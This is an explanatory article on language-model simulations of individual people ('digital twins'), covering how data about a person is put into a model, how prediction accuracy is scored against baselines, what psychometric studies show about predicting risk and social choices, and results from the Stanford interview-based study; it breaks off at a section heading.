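# Which data about a person make a language model's simulation of them choose as they do

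## How a person is simulated and how a match is measured

A simulated individual is a language model that a researcher has set up to answer as one particular real person. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It starts with no information about the person, so the researcher provides some, such as the person's age and politics, a paragraph they once wrote, old questionnaire answers, an interview, or a log of earlier decisions. The model then answers new questions, and the researcher compares its answers with the person's own. Some researchers and companies call the simulation a "digital twin".

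Firms already sell such simulations, and social scientists would like to use them to try out a survey or an intervention before paying for human participants. Two large studies set most of the conventions for measuring how well the simulations work. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues at Stanford (2024) had an automated voice interviewer question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then built several simulations of each person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues at Columbia (2025) ran 19 new studies on people who had earlier answered more than 500 questions and on simulations of those people, called digital twins. Three of the Stanford researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations and has raised $100 million.

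### Putting a person into a model

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and puts data about the person into the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers. The prompt that Park and colleagues use starts with an instruction to answer each question exactly as this person would. The person's data follow in labelled blocks. The prompt then lists up to four questions, each with its answer options or an allowed range of numbers, and the model must return one of the options word for word or a number within the range. If the input includes the person's survey answers, the researchers first delete the answer they want to predict or, for a personality trait, every item on that trait.

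The information about the person in such a prompt is the conditioning data. It comes in several forms:

- Demographics: a white man of 50 who calls himself conservative and a strong Republican.
- A self-description: a 20-year-old from New York City writes that they like sports, nature and new restaurants, and live with both parents and a younger sister.
- A survey history: the question whether sex before marriage is wrong, the answer the person chose, and then a few hundred more such pairs.
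- An interview: a participant recalls growing up in a rural town with more cows than people, mostly in the care of babysitters or alone.
- A behavioural record: in a gambling task the person chose the risky option, lost 11 points, and chose the safe option next.

These data differ enormously in length. The Stanford demographic profile has five facts, the interviews average about 6,500 words of the participant's own speech, and the Columbia survey histories are about 128,000 characters long.

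Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of human answers, so that its weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) shift towards what people did. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) build each training example from two tasks that the same person completed. The model receives the rules of the first task, the person's moves in it and the rules of the second task, and must predict the person's moves in the second. Only its predictions of moves count in training, not its predictions of the surrounding text about points won or lost. It predicts each move from everything that precedes it, including the person's earlier moves in the second task.

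Comparisons between the two methods need care because fine-tuning usually adds a second source of information, which is other people's data. A model trained on a thousand other people's answers to a question may score well by reproducing how people generally answer it, even with little information about the individual. Researchers therefore test on held-out people, whose data was not used in training. Asano and colleagues train on about four fifths of their participants and test on the rest, and in a separate run they also hold out whole tasks. The two methods can be combined by giving a fine-tuned model one person's interview or game record in its prompt.

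### The games and the lottery

An economic game is a structured choice about money whose outcome usually depends on other players. The first five rows below list the stakes used in the Stanford study. The ultimatum game appears in its standard form, and the lottery pair is an invented example.

| Task | Rules and payoffs | Choice that earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | One player divides $5 with another, who has no say. | Keep it all. |
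| Trust game, first mover | The player holds $3 and may send any part of it. Each dollar sent arrives as $3. | Send everything, if second movers return more than a third on average. |
| Trust game, second mover | The player decides how much of the tripled sum to send back. | Return nothing. |
| Public goods game | Four players hold $4 each. The experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and splits it equally among the four. | Contribute nothing. |
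| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate: $6 each. Both defect: $4 each. One defects alone: $8 for the defector, $2 for the other. | Defect. |
| Ultimatum game | A proposer offers a split. If the responder accepts, both take their shares; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. | Responder: accept anything above zero. Proposer: offer the least that responders will accept. |
| Two lotteries | $5 for certain, or an even chance of $12 or nothing. | The gamble, worth $6 on average. |

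In the public goods game, each of four players starts with $4 and decides how much to contribute. Each contributed dollar is doubled and split equally among the four, so the contributor loses fifty cents on it whatever the others do. But if all four contribute everything, each leaves with $8 instead of $4. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure with two players. Defecting always earns a player $2 more than cooperating, but both players earn less if both defect than if both cooperate.

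The first move in the trust game differs from the other decisions because the earnings-maximising choice depends on what the second mover is assumed to do. In the textbook analysis, a selfish second mover returns nothing, so the first mover should send nothing. Park and colleagues based their calculation on what their participants did. Second movers returned an average of 47% of the tripled sum, so each dollar sent brought back about $1.41, and the most profitable choice was to send all three dollars. The choice of standard affects whether a simulation counts as hyper-rational, meaning that it tends to choose closer to the earnings-maximising option than real people do. A simulation that sends less than people do looks too rational by the textbook standard but not rational enough by Park and colleagues' standard.

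Most of these choices are incentivised, meaning that the participant has real money at stake, though the amount varies. The Stanford participants knew that one of the five games would decide their bonus but not which one. Asano and colleagues drew one of nine tasks at random after collecting the data and paid £3 extra to the 50 highest scorers in it. When a bonus depends on rank, a participant who wants to earn the most may do better to choose a riskier lottery, even if its average payoff is lower.

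### Distance from the real choice

The plainest score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between prediction and actual choice. For n people with predictions p and actual choices a, it is

MAE = (|p₁ − a₁| + |p₂ − a₂| + … + |pₙ − aₙ|) / n.

To compare games with different stakes, researchers rescale every choice so that 0 is the smallest possible amount and 1 is the largest. Giving $2 of $5 in the dictator game becomes 0.4, so a prediction of $3, or 0.6, is off by 0.2. The prisoner's dilemma allows only 0 or 1, so a wrong prediction is off by 1, which adds 0.2 to that person's average error over five games.

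Peng and colleagues report accuracy as 1 minus the MAE divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. Such figures look better than they are because even random answers score well above zero. Two random answers on a seven-point scale differ by about 2.3 points on average, which gives an accuracy of 0.62, and random answers to the Columbia questions scored 0.629. On the Stanford attitude questions, "accuracy" instead means the share of answers that match exactly.

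A forecaster can also achieve a small error without knowing anything about the individuals. Suppose five people give away 0, 20, 50, 50 and 80 out of 100, an average of 40. A forecaster who predicts 40 for everyone misses by 40, 20, 10, 10 and 40, an average error of 24, or 0.24 on the rescaled measure. This is the sample-mean baseline, which uses no information about the individual. A second forecaster predicts 50, 60, 80, 80 and 100. She misses by 50, 40, 30, 30 and 20, an average of 34, so she does worse by MAE. But she puts the five people in the right order with nearly the right relative spacing. The correlation between her predictions and the real gifts (a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two series rise and fall together) is about 0.999. The first forecaster's predictions have no correlation with the gifts because they are the same for everyone.

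Nearly all of the second forecaster's error comes from predicting too high on average. Her predictions average 74, while the people averaged 40, and subtracting 34 from each prediction reduces her error to 8.8. Anyone who knew the group's average from a small pilot would much prefer her predictions to the constant. MAE penalises errors in level, spread and order, while correlation measures only how closely the predictions rise and fall with the actual answers.

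Predicting the median, 50, for all five lowers the error to 22, so the median is a better constant prediction than the mean. Something similar happens with real models. One of Park and colleagues' fine-tuned models gave every participant the same choice in each game, and its error of 0.25 was lower than that of the sample mean (0.28) and of every simulation that worked from a prompt alone.

When a model gives probabilities instead of a single answer, researchers can use the negative log likelihood, the score that Asano and colleagues report. For one choice it is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person takes the risky lottery and the model had given it a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.22. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. The score also depends on the number of options.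 Giving every option equal probability scores 0.69 with two options and 3.40 with thirty. A score that is poor for a choice between two lotteries may therefore be excellent on another task, so scores are mainly useful for comparisons on the same task.

### Ordering people, or ordering games

The correlation of 0.999 above is an across-person correlation, which measures how well the predictions for one question rank people from low to high as their real choices do. A within-person correlation measures how well the predictions for one person follow that person's own highs and lows over several questions. The same simulation can score high on one and low on the other.

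Suppose that in three games people hand over an average of 30, 50 and 70 out of 100. One participant gives 20, 45 and 60, and a more generous one gives 40, 55 and 80. A model that predicts the averages for both participants reaches a within-person correlation of 0.99 with each, without using any data about either. Because it predicts the same amount for both in each game, it cannot identify the more generous one.

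Peng and colleagues point out that the Stanford study correlates across questions within each person, while they correlate across people for each question. They give this as a reason why the Stanford correlations are so much higher. They add that social scientists more often want across-person correlations, because they ask who will vote for a candidate or buy a product. Park and colleagues concede the point for their games, where the within-person figure "largely rewards knowing which games elicit larger amounts", and they also report the across-person figures. Simulations built from demographics alone reach a correlation of 0.56 within persons and 0.04 across them. Even the participants' own choices two weeks later correlate with their first choices at 0.90 within persons and 0.44 across them.

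The across-person correlation is more informative than the within-person correlation for judging conditioning data, because the data are meant to distinguish one person from another. The latter could serve a similar purpose if researchers first subtracted each game's average from both the predictions and the choices.

Constant predictions cause another, smaller problem because their correlation is undefined. Peng and colleagues count it as zero when they compare kinds of twin. Park and colleagues leave undefined values out of their within-person averages, which favors a model that often gives the same answer.

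### What to compare a score with

People do not repeat their own answers perfectly either. Test-retest consistency measures how closely a person's second set of answers matches the first. To measure it, the Stanford participants retook the surveys and games after two weeks, and their second choices in the games differed from their first by 0.21 on average. Random guessing has an error of 0.39 on these games, and predicting the sample mean for everyone has an error of 0.28. A prediction that ignores individual differences is therefore only 0.07 worse than the participants' own consistency, and most of the improvement that conditioning data could make to the MAE has to fall within that 0.07.

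A model can beat the retest benchmark, because two noisy choices by the same person can be further from each other than either is from that person's average choice. For example, if someone gives 40, 50 or 60 with equal chance, their retest choice will differ from their earlier one by 8.9 on average, whereas a model that always predicts 50 will miss by 6.7 on average.

Many researchers divide the simulation's accuracy by the retest accuracy and call the result normalised (or relative) accuracy. If a simulation matches 72% of a person's answers and the person matches 80% of them on the retest, the normalised accuracy is 0.90. The division accounts for questions that people answer inconsistently, but it also raises the scores of poor predictions. With a retest accuracy of 0.80, the random answers that scored 0.629 in the Columbia study would score 0.79. Park and colleagues compute the ratio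 for each person, but they cannot use it for MAE because some participants made identical choices both times, so their retest error is zero and the ratio would require dividing by it.

Two further baselines help isolate what the personal data contribute. Peng and colleagues ask the same model the same question with no information about anyone (an "empty persona"), which gives the model's default answer. They also run a version with demographics only. A simulation given a long interview or survey history has to match the person better than both baselines, and in the games better than the sample mean as well, before the match can be credited to that history.

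The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of baseline. In the Stanford study, interviews and survey answers together brought the simulations much closer to what people said about politics, religion and family, but predicted their choices in the games with no less error than five demographic facts did. Data that improve predictions of stated attitudes may therefore not improve predictions of choices. This leaves open which inputs, if any, bring a simulation closer to what the person does when there is money to keep, share or risk.

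## How well people's self-reports and other choices predict their choices

Data about a person can improve a simulation of their choice only if the data contain information about that choice. Psychologists and economists were studying how much information such data contain before language models existed. They have the same people fill in questionnaires, play games and choose between lotteries, then correlate the results across people. If people's stated taste for risk barely correlates with the risks they take in a paid task, even a very capable model is unlikely to predict those risks much better when given their statements.

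### Saying and taking risks

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017), 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day in Basel or Berlin completing 39 measures of risk taking. Twenty-two measures came from five questionnaires. Some questions were general (do you take risks or avoid them?) and others described a hypothetical case, such as rafting at high water. Nine measures came from eight tasks, such as pumping up a simulated balloon that could burst or choosing between lotteries. Seven of the tasks had real money at stake. The last eight measures were participants' reports of risky things they actually do, such as smoking, drinking and gambling.

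The table gives the average correlation between pairs of measures, after Frey and colleagues removed the effects of age, sex and study centre. The last row comes from 109 participants who repeated everything six months later.

| | Self-ratings | Reported risky activities | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Reported risky activities | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Tasks | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
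| Same measure, six months later | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The correlation of 0.06 between self-ratings and tasks means that a typical self-rating accounts for less than half a percent (0.06 squared) of the variation in a typical task. The tasks are barely better at predicting one another. When Frey and colleagues ranked all participants on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages were spread almost as narrowly as averages of random ranks would have been.

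The retest figure for tasks is much higher, at 0.46. So a person's result in one task predicts their result in the same task half a year later far better than it predicts their result in a different task on the same day. This suggests that a behavioural record used for prediction should come from something very close to the choice one wants to predict.

Frey and colleagues also found a general factor, a single underlying dimension that could account for the correlations among many measures. It was very stable, with a retest correlation of 0.85. It accounted for variation in the self-ratings and the reported activities, but for little or none in the tasks. Some of the lottery tasks shared a smaller, less stable factor. Ralph Hertwig, one of the researchers, concluded in a press release carried by the science news service idw that the tasks clearly do not assess risk preference across situations.

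### What noise does to a correlation

Some of this weakness could be plain noise. If people answer inconsistently, two measures of exactly the same thing will correlate imperfectly. The attenuation formula describes the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that is not random error. Researchers often estimate it by testing people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. Suppose a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, a game has a reliability of 0.5, and the true correlation between what they measure is 0.5. The observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.32, so a moderate relation will look weak.

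Unreliable measurement explains only a small part of the weak correlation in the risk data. With reliabilities of 0.68 and 0.46, a self-rating and a task that measured the same thing would correlate at about 0.56, but the observed average was 0.06. Dividing 0.06 by 0.56 gives a true correlation of roughly 0.11. When Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, the correlations rose substantially, but the gap between self-ratings and tasks remained. They warn against taking individual corrected values at face value, since dividing by a low reliability can inflate a correlation enormously.

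The formula also limits how accurate a simulation can be. Even a predictor that gave every person's average choice without error, and so had a reliability of 1, would correlate with people's choices on a single occasion at no more than the square root of the choices' reliability. That limit is about 0.68 for Frey's tasks and about 0.66 for the Stanford games, where participants' choices two weeks apart correlated at 0.44. An across-person correlation of 0.4 in such a game would therefore be a fairly good result for a simulation.

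Later work lowers the limit for risk tasks. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 risk measures from 33 long-running panels with 579,114 respondents. They estimate a reliability of 0.61 for self-ratings and 0.25 for behavioural measures. Even a perfect predictor of a behavioural measure would therefore correlate with it at no more than 0.5. Different kinds of measure again correlated at around 0.1 or lower.

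Bagaïni and colleagues' results count against noise as the main reason risk measures disagree. If noise were the main reason, reliable measures should correlate more strongly than unreliable ones, but reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how strongly pairs of measures correlated. Whether both measures were of the same kind explained 7.5%, and whether both concerned the same area of life, such as investment or health, explained 11.2%. The pooled figures are a less direct check. The behavioural measures correlated with each other at 0.20 on average and had a reliability of 0.25, which the attenuation formula turns into a true correlation of 0.8. That would mean risk tasks measure much the same thing and measure it badly. The same calculation on Frey's averages gives 0.17. Neither estimate is very trustworthy, because each divides averages over quite different sets of tasks,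 and because a person's mood that day can affect both tasks in a session.

A simulation would rarely have to work from one questionnaire scale or one task, so it is worth asking what a whole battery could do. Suppose n measures correlate at r with each other and at s with the target. Their sum then correlates with the target at

n × s / √(n + n(n − 1) × r).

Frey's average correlations imply that the sum of all 22 self-ratings would correlate with a given task at about 0.12, and the sum of eight other task measures at about 0.18. So a record of other gambles predicts better even though it is much shorter, but it still accounts for only about 3% of the variation. These figures are rough because they treat every pair of measures as average, and a prediction that gave more weight to the most similar tasks should do better.

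### Games with other people

Choices about other people's money are more closely related to each other. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Econographics*, measured 21 economic behaviours in a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, with money at stake wherever possible. They then used principal components analysis, which replaces many correlated variables with a few weighted combinations that retain as much of the variation as possible. Six combinations summarised the 21 behaviours:

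| Component | Behaviours that belong to it |
|---|---|
| Generosity | Giving in the dictator game; sending money in the trust game; returning money there after a small transfer and after a large one |
| Punishment | Paying to punish a second mover who returned nothing; paying to punish the first mover who had trusted; impatience |
| Inequality aversion and buying price | Dislike of having more than another person; dislike of having less; the price offered for a lottery ticket; caution in two tasks that ask how large a lottery's prize must be |
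| Selling price | The price demanded for the same ticket; caution about lotteries with gains, with losses and with both |
| Uncertainty | Dislike of unknown odds; dislike of lotteries whose odds are themselves drawn by lot |
| Overconfidence | Overrating one's score, one's rank and the precision of one's knowledge |

Within the generosity group the correlations run from 0.34 to 0.86, far above any in Frey's tasks. Part of the difference arises because Chapman and colleagues elicited many of the behaviours twice and used the repeats to correct for measurement error. Their figures are therefore closer to the true correlation in the formula than to the correlation between two single choices. Two of the four behaviours are also the same player's responses in one trust game, so some agreement between them is expected. Still, dictator giving and trust are decisions with different rules, and people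 who are generous in one tend to be generous in the other.

Risk behaviours fall into two largely independent groups, with what people would pay for a lottery ticket in one and what they would demand to sell it in the other. A record of someone's selling prices would therefore be a poor guide to what they would pay as a buyer. *Is it All Connected?* (Dean and Ortoleva, 2015) found a strong correlation, in a laboratory sample of 190, between loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) and the endowment effect (demanding more for a thing than one would pay for it). But risk choices and social choices were mostly unrelated in Chapman's sample, apart from a link between inequality aversion and buying prices.

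Correlations of this kind don't yet show that a person's choices in one setting can be used to predict their choices in another. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, tried to make such predictions for 174 Swiss university students. The students repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with another participant, and 160 of them did so again in a second session. A statistical model sorted them into types by the weight they put on the other person's earnings. The researchers didn't specify in advance what the types should be.

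The students fell into three types. The strongly altruistic students, roughly 40%, would on average give up 86 cents to raise the other person's earnings by a dollar when they were ahead, and 19 cents when they were behind. The moderately altruistic half would give up 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. The remaining tenth were "behindness averse" and would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone who had more than they did. In the second session, 76% of the students were the same type as in the first.

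The students also played ten trust games as second movers, in which the cost of repaying the first mover's trust rose from nothing to a large sum. Personality, cognitive skills, age, gender, income and field of study together explained 5.9% of the variation in whether they repaid it. When Bruhin and colleagues added a prediction calculated from each student's type, the share explained rose to 34.9%. In two further games, where students could pay to reward or punish another player, the share rose from 3.5% to 26.7%. Adding preferences estimated separately for each student raised these shares only to 37.4% and 30.2%, probably because the separate estimates fit a good deal of noise. Knowing which of three types a student belonged to was therefore nearly as useful for predicting these choices as having the full record used to assign the type.

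The increase from 5.9% to 34.9% overstates how much the types reveal about individuals, as within-person correlations also do. The type-based prediction changes with the cost of repaying, while a student's age does not, so some of the gain must come from people generally repaying less when it costs more. The regressions do not include a prediction from one average set of preferences for everybody, which would have shown how much of the gain this explains. The types do distinguish people to some extent, since the strongly altruistic students kept repaying at costs where most others had stopped.

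According to their estimated preferences, behindness-averse students should never repay trust, but they repaid it about as often as the moderate altruists did. Both altruistic types punished unfair players, although the model predicted that they never would. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that an obviously kind or unkind act changes how people weigh another person's earnings, and a series of simple divisions of money contains no such act.

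Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues found similar evidence outside the student laboratory. They ran dictator, trust and public goods games with a Danish online panel over more than a year and concluded that people's preferences about how money is divided are partly stable across games and over time. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) use a language model to predict choices in new games from choices in old ones.

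### Demographics and personality

Demographic facts and personality scores are the easiest conditioning data to collect, but they predict choices poorly in most of these studies. The 5.9% and 3.5% above are for both combined, with cognitive skills included. Bruhin and colleagues also report that none of these variables correlated with a student's type, so a model given only a demographic profile and a personality test could not infer the type label that proved useful. However, university students differ little in age and education, so these facts could matter more in the general population. In Chapman and colleagues' representative sample, education and income were the demographic variables most strongly linked to the six components, and people with higher cognitive ability were more generous, more patient and less inclined to punish.

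Frey and colleagues compared risk preferences with Big Five personality scores taken about two years earlier from 297 participants. Open and extraverted people scored higher on the general risk factor, and conscientious and agreeable people scored lower. These associations were weak, and the general factor is almost unrelated to behaviour in the tasks. The factor that some lottery tasks shared was only weakly related to numeracy. Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023), in *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, found a similar split in two large data sets. People with better numeracy or working memory described themselves as slightly more tolerant of risk, but on average they behaved no differently in risk tasks, and the relation varied a lot from task to task.

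Narrower traits may be more useful. *Anti-Sociality Increases Strategic Game Play* found that people with more antisocial personality traits tended to extract as much as they could from the other player in trust, reciprocity and punishment games. An interview might reveal such traits when a list of demographic facts would not.

### Noisy choices or the wrong questions

One explanation Frey and colleagues offer for their results is that people construct a preference during the task, from the wording, the format and their state that day, rather than bringing a fixed one to it. Self-ratings would then be more stable because they draw on memories of many real situations. If so, neither an interview nor a log of other tasks would help a model much in predicting a person's choices, and the only really useful record would be of the same task or a near copy of it.

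The other reading is that self-reports are at fault. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which self-rated impulsivity correlated at about 0.5 with other people's descriptions of the person, while behavioural tasks correlated with those descriptions at about 0.1. This suggests that self-reports do measure something real, but it may be how someone lives rather than how they divide five dollars with a stranger. If so, past choices should predict new choices where past statements cannot, and we could infer little from the failure of a long interview about how well a record of games would predict them.

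The first reading, that choices are mostly noise and task-specific habit, fits risk better, because even other paid gambles predict risky choices poorly. The second, that self-reports are the problem, is more plausible for giving and trust, because generosity does carry over from one game to another. If the first is right, a simulation with someone's dictator and trust games in its prompt should do little better in a public goods game than one with a two-hour interview. If the second is right, the simulation with the games should do clearly better. On either reading, a log of lottery choices should help little in the public goods game.

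## The Stanford study: four kinds of self-report tested on attitudes and personality

Questionnaire answers predict paid choices poorly but should predict other questionnaire answers much better, so attitudes and personality are a favourable test for a simulated individual. Park and colleagues compared how well four kinds of self-report from the same 1,052 American adults predicted these traits: demographic facts, a self-description, survey answers and a long interview. The study first appeared in 2024. A November 2026 revision used a newer model, more conditions and fewer questions, and its figures differ from those people usually quote.

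### Two hours of talk, then the questionnaires

A recruitment firm found the participants in an online panel and filled quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party, but 35% of the sample were Democrats, against a target of 27%, and only 2% had not finished high school, against a target of 11%. Participants received $60 for a first round that began with the interview. They then answered the core of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running questionnaire on American life and opinion, and played the five paid games. Next they completed the 44-item Big Five inventory, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and took part in five short experiments. Finally, they wrote a paragraph introducing themselves as they might to a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated the questionnaires, games and experiments for another $30. The final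 sample of 1,052 consists of those who finished both rounds, 72% of the people who finished the first.

The researchers shortened an existing interview script from the American Voices Project, in which sociologists interview Americans about their lives. They used an existing script so that they could not tailor the questions to the answers they wanted to predict. Participants first had about ten minutes to tell the story of their lives. Later questions covered the neighbourhood, the police, politics, health, religion, debts, work and hopes for the future. After each reply, a language model either generated a follow-up question or moved to the next item in the script. Each participant answered 99 scripted questions and about 82 follow-ups, using 6,491 words on average.

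Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 then answered for every participant in five conditions. In the demographic condition it had only the person's age, gender, race, political ideology and party. In the other four it had the self-description, the person's GSS and Big Five answers, the interview transcript, or both the survey answers and the transcript. Letting the model reason for longer made no difference to its accuracy in a trial on 64 participants.

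Some questions appear in both the interview and the GSS, such as whether the participant's mother worked for pay while they were growing up, so a model with the transcript could copy the answer. The researchers therefore paired every GSS question with every interview question (54,694 pairs), had a language model flag near-duplicates, and checked the flags by hand. They dropped 27 of the 177 multiple-choice questions, including the one about star signs, which a model could work out from the date of birth given in the interview. Keeping all 177 would have raised the interview simulations' score from 69.4% to 72.4%.

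The rule for survey answers is looser, because the researchers remove only the GSS answer being predicted and leave in the answers to related questions. For example, when the model predicts someone's view of sex before marriage, it already has their view of sex between teenagers aged 14 to 16.

### Attitudes

The table gives the share of the 150 remaining GSS answers that each simulation matched exactly, with two measures for the Big Five.

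| Information about the person | GSS answers matched | Big Five, within-person correlation | Big Five, MAE (scale from 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Survey | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Survey plus interview | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Participants' own retest | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Predicting the sample's most common answer to each question for everybody would match 59.3% of participants' answers. Simulations based on demographics do one percentage point better than that, and those based on self-descriptions do less than half a point better. Participants' consistency with their own answers is roughly 20 points above the 59.3% baseline. Simulations based on either a survey history or an interview close about half of that gap, and those based on both close about two thirds.

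Demographics help so little partly because the model relies on them too heavily. Across 92 political and social questions, participants' answers correlate with their ideology at 0.26 on average, ignoring the sign. In the demographic simulations the average is 0.57, so simulated conservatives give conservative answers far more consistently than the real ones do. With survey and interview data it falls to 0.38, which is still too high.

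Simulations built from self-descriptions do worse than those built from demographics on political questions, but better on facts and behaviours. Park and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On political questions, kappa is 0.07 for self-descriptions and 0.16 for demographics. On facts and behaviours, it is 0.15 for self-descriptions and 0.08 for demographics. This may be because people introducing themselves to a stranger mention their family and hobbies sooner than their political party.

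The interview and the survey history work equally well overall, but each is better on different questions. Interviews lead by 4.4 points on facts and behaviours and by 3.7 on self-descriptions such as health, happiness and social class. Survey answers lead by 3.2 points on gender, sexuality and family and by 2.6 on confidence in institutions, where the model can predict one attitude from several similar ones. Because their strengths differ, combining the two adds another three points.

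A simulation might also reach a decent score by giving nearly everyone the model's default answers. To check this for 200 participants, the researchers ran the model with no information about anyone, as Peng and colleagues had done. The demographic simulations matched the default answers 75% of the time and the person's own answers only 61% of the time. The survey-plus-interview simulations matched the default answers 64% of the time and the person's own 73% of the time. So on attitudes, the richer data make the model answer more like the individual.

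The retest comparison slightly overstates the accuracy of the simulations that use survey answers. Participants gave those answers in the same round as the answers the model had to predict, so a passing mood or opinion could affect both. Against the answers from two weeks later, the survey-plus-interview simulations score 70.7% instead of 72.8%, and the survey simulations 67.7% instead of 69.3%. The interview simulations lose only about one point and the demographic ones almost nothing. The participants' 79.5% measures agreement between answers given two weeks apart, so 70.7% is arguably the fairer number to compare with it.

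The five experiments test whether a simulated sample reacts to a change in a story or task as the real sample did. In one, participants read that a nursing-home employee had switched patients' medications, either on purpose or by accident, and the researchers counted how many then chose a task about blame and punishment. With survey and interview data, the sizes of the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.92, though this is a rough figure because there were only five experiments. The median simulated effect was 4.9 times too large with these data and 8.2 times too large with demographics alone. A researcher who used these effects to plan the size of a real study would recruit far too few people.

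### Personality

Even the demographic simulations, which use only five facts about each person, reach a correlation of 0.73 on the Big Five. This is a within-person correlation, and people generally rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model that predicts a typical profile for everyone will do well. In fact, predicting the sample mean for every participant gives an MAE of 0.65, the same as the demographic simulations.

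Park and colleagues report lower correlations across people, at 0.56 for the interview simulations and 0.86 for the participants' own retest. So the interview does contain information about who is more anxious or outgoing than others, but much less than a reader would infer from the 0.83 in the table.

Survey answers and interviews identify a person's high and low traits equally well, but the survey simulations have the smaller error. The interview simulations exaggerate the differences between a person's traits, by 10% in the median case, and their estimates of the person's average rating are further off. This may be because the survey condition includes the person's ratings on the other four traits, which show how readily they choose the ends of a scale, while an interview does not.

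The interview helps most with neuroticism. Compared with demographics, it reduces the error on that trait by 0.14 and on each of the other four traits by 0.06 to 0.08. The difference arises because the interview script includes direct questions about depression, anxiety, stress and ways of coping. In the transcripts, the researchers found stated or implied answers to 84% of the neuroticism items but only 29% of the openness items.

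### What the model takes from an interview

When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, leaving about 1,300 words on average, accuracy on the GSS fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. The shortened transcripts kept about three quarters of the full interview's advantage over demographics. A 24-minute interview might not work as well, because it would have to skip many topics, while a random fifth of a long conversation still touches on most of them.

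The exact wording matters even less. The researchers had a language model rewrite the transcripts as bullet points that kept the facts but not the person's manner of speaking. Accuracy with the bullet points was 68.7%, so nearly all the useful information is in what people said rather than how they said it.

Park and colleagues identify two ways the model gets from a transcript to an answer. The first is retrieval, where the transcript already contains the answer, though the interviewer had asked about something else. A participant who talks about their health and mentions being too disabled to work has also answered the survey question about employment. The second is inference, where the model combines a statement with general knowledge. In their example, a participant says they are enrolled in school, and the GSS question is whether they have a supervisor at work. The transcript doesn't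 contain the answer, but a full-time student is unlikely to have a job and therefore unlikely to have a supervisor.

To estimate how often this happens, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 transcripts and look for the answer to each of the 150 questions. The transcripts stated 10.5% of the answers outright, and they stated or implied 41.4%. Coverage was very uneven:

| Type of question | Stated | Stated or implied |
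|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviours | 32% | 70% |
| Self-descriptions | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |

The interview's lead over the survey history tended to be larger on questions that more transcripts answered outright, with a correlation of 0.51 across questions. A large part of what an interview adds to a questionnaire is therefore answers that the model can retrieve from the transcript, even with the near-duplicates removed.

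Retrieval and inference do not account for the whole advantage, because the interview simulations still beat the demographic ones by 5 points on answers that the transcripts neither stated nor clearly implied. The researchers do not explain this gap. Many weak clues may together support a good guess even when none of them clearly implies the answer. The count may also have missed some implied answers, since the same model did the counting and ran the simulations.

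### Training on other people's answers

For comparison with these prompted simulations, Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model with public weights, on participants' answers and tested it on people left out of the training. With survey answers and interviews in its prompt, the fine-tuned model matched 75.2% of GSS answers, up from 69.0% before training. A version trained with only demographics in the prompt matched 62.2%.

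The researchers also tried gradient-boosted trees, a standard statistical method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. They fitted a separate set of trees for each GSS question to predict a person's answer from their other survey answers and demographics. The trees reached 72.6%, practically the same as the 72.8% that Claude Opus 5.5 reached with surveys and interviews.

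These results help to separate the limits of the data from the limits of the model. With only the five demographic facts, trees reach 62.1%, the fine-tuned model 62.2% and the prompted model 60.4%. These three very different methods score about the same, even though the first two were trained on some 840 other people's answers to each question. A better model is therefore unlikely to get much more out of the five facts.

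The trees need other people's answers to the question they predict. With 200 such answers per question, they score 69.8%, about the same as the interview simulations score with none. A survey firm that can ask 840 people a question hardly needs a language model to predict a few more people's answers. The prompted simulations are more useful for a question that nobody has asked yet. The language model also has an advantage in using interviews. When the researchers converted each transcript into a list of numbers summarising its content and gave that to the trees, accuracy was 61.6%, no better than with demographics.

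The fine-tuned model's 75.2% does not show that fine-tuning would help with new questions, because the model had trained on other people's answers to every question in the test. On the Big Five, where it had the same advantage, its within-person correlation was 0.84, slightly below the prompted model's 0.86.

### Where the 85% comes from

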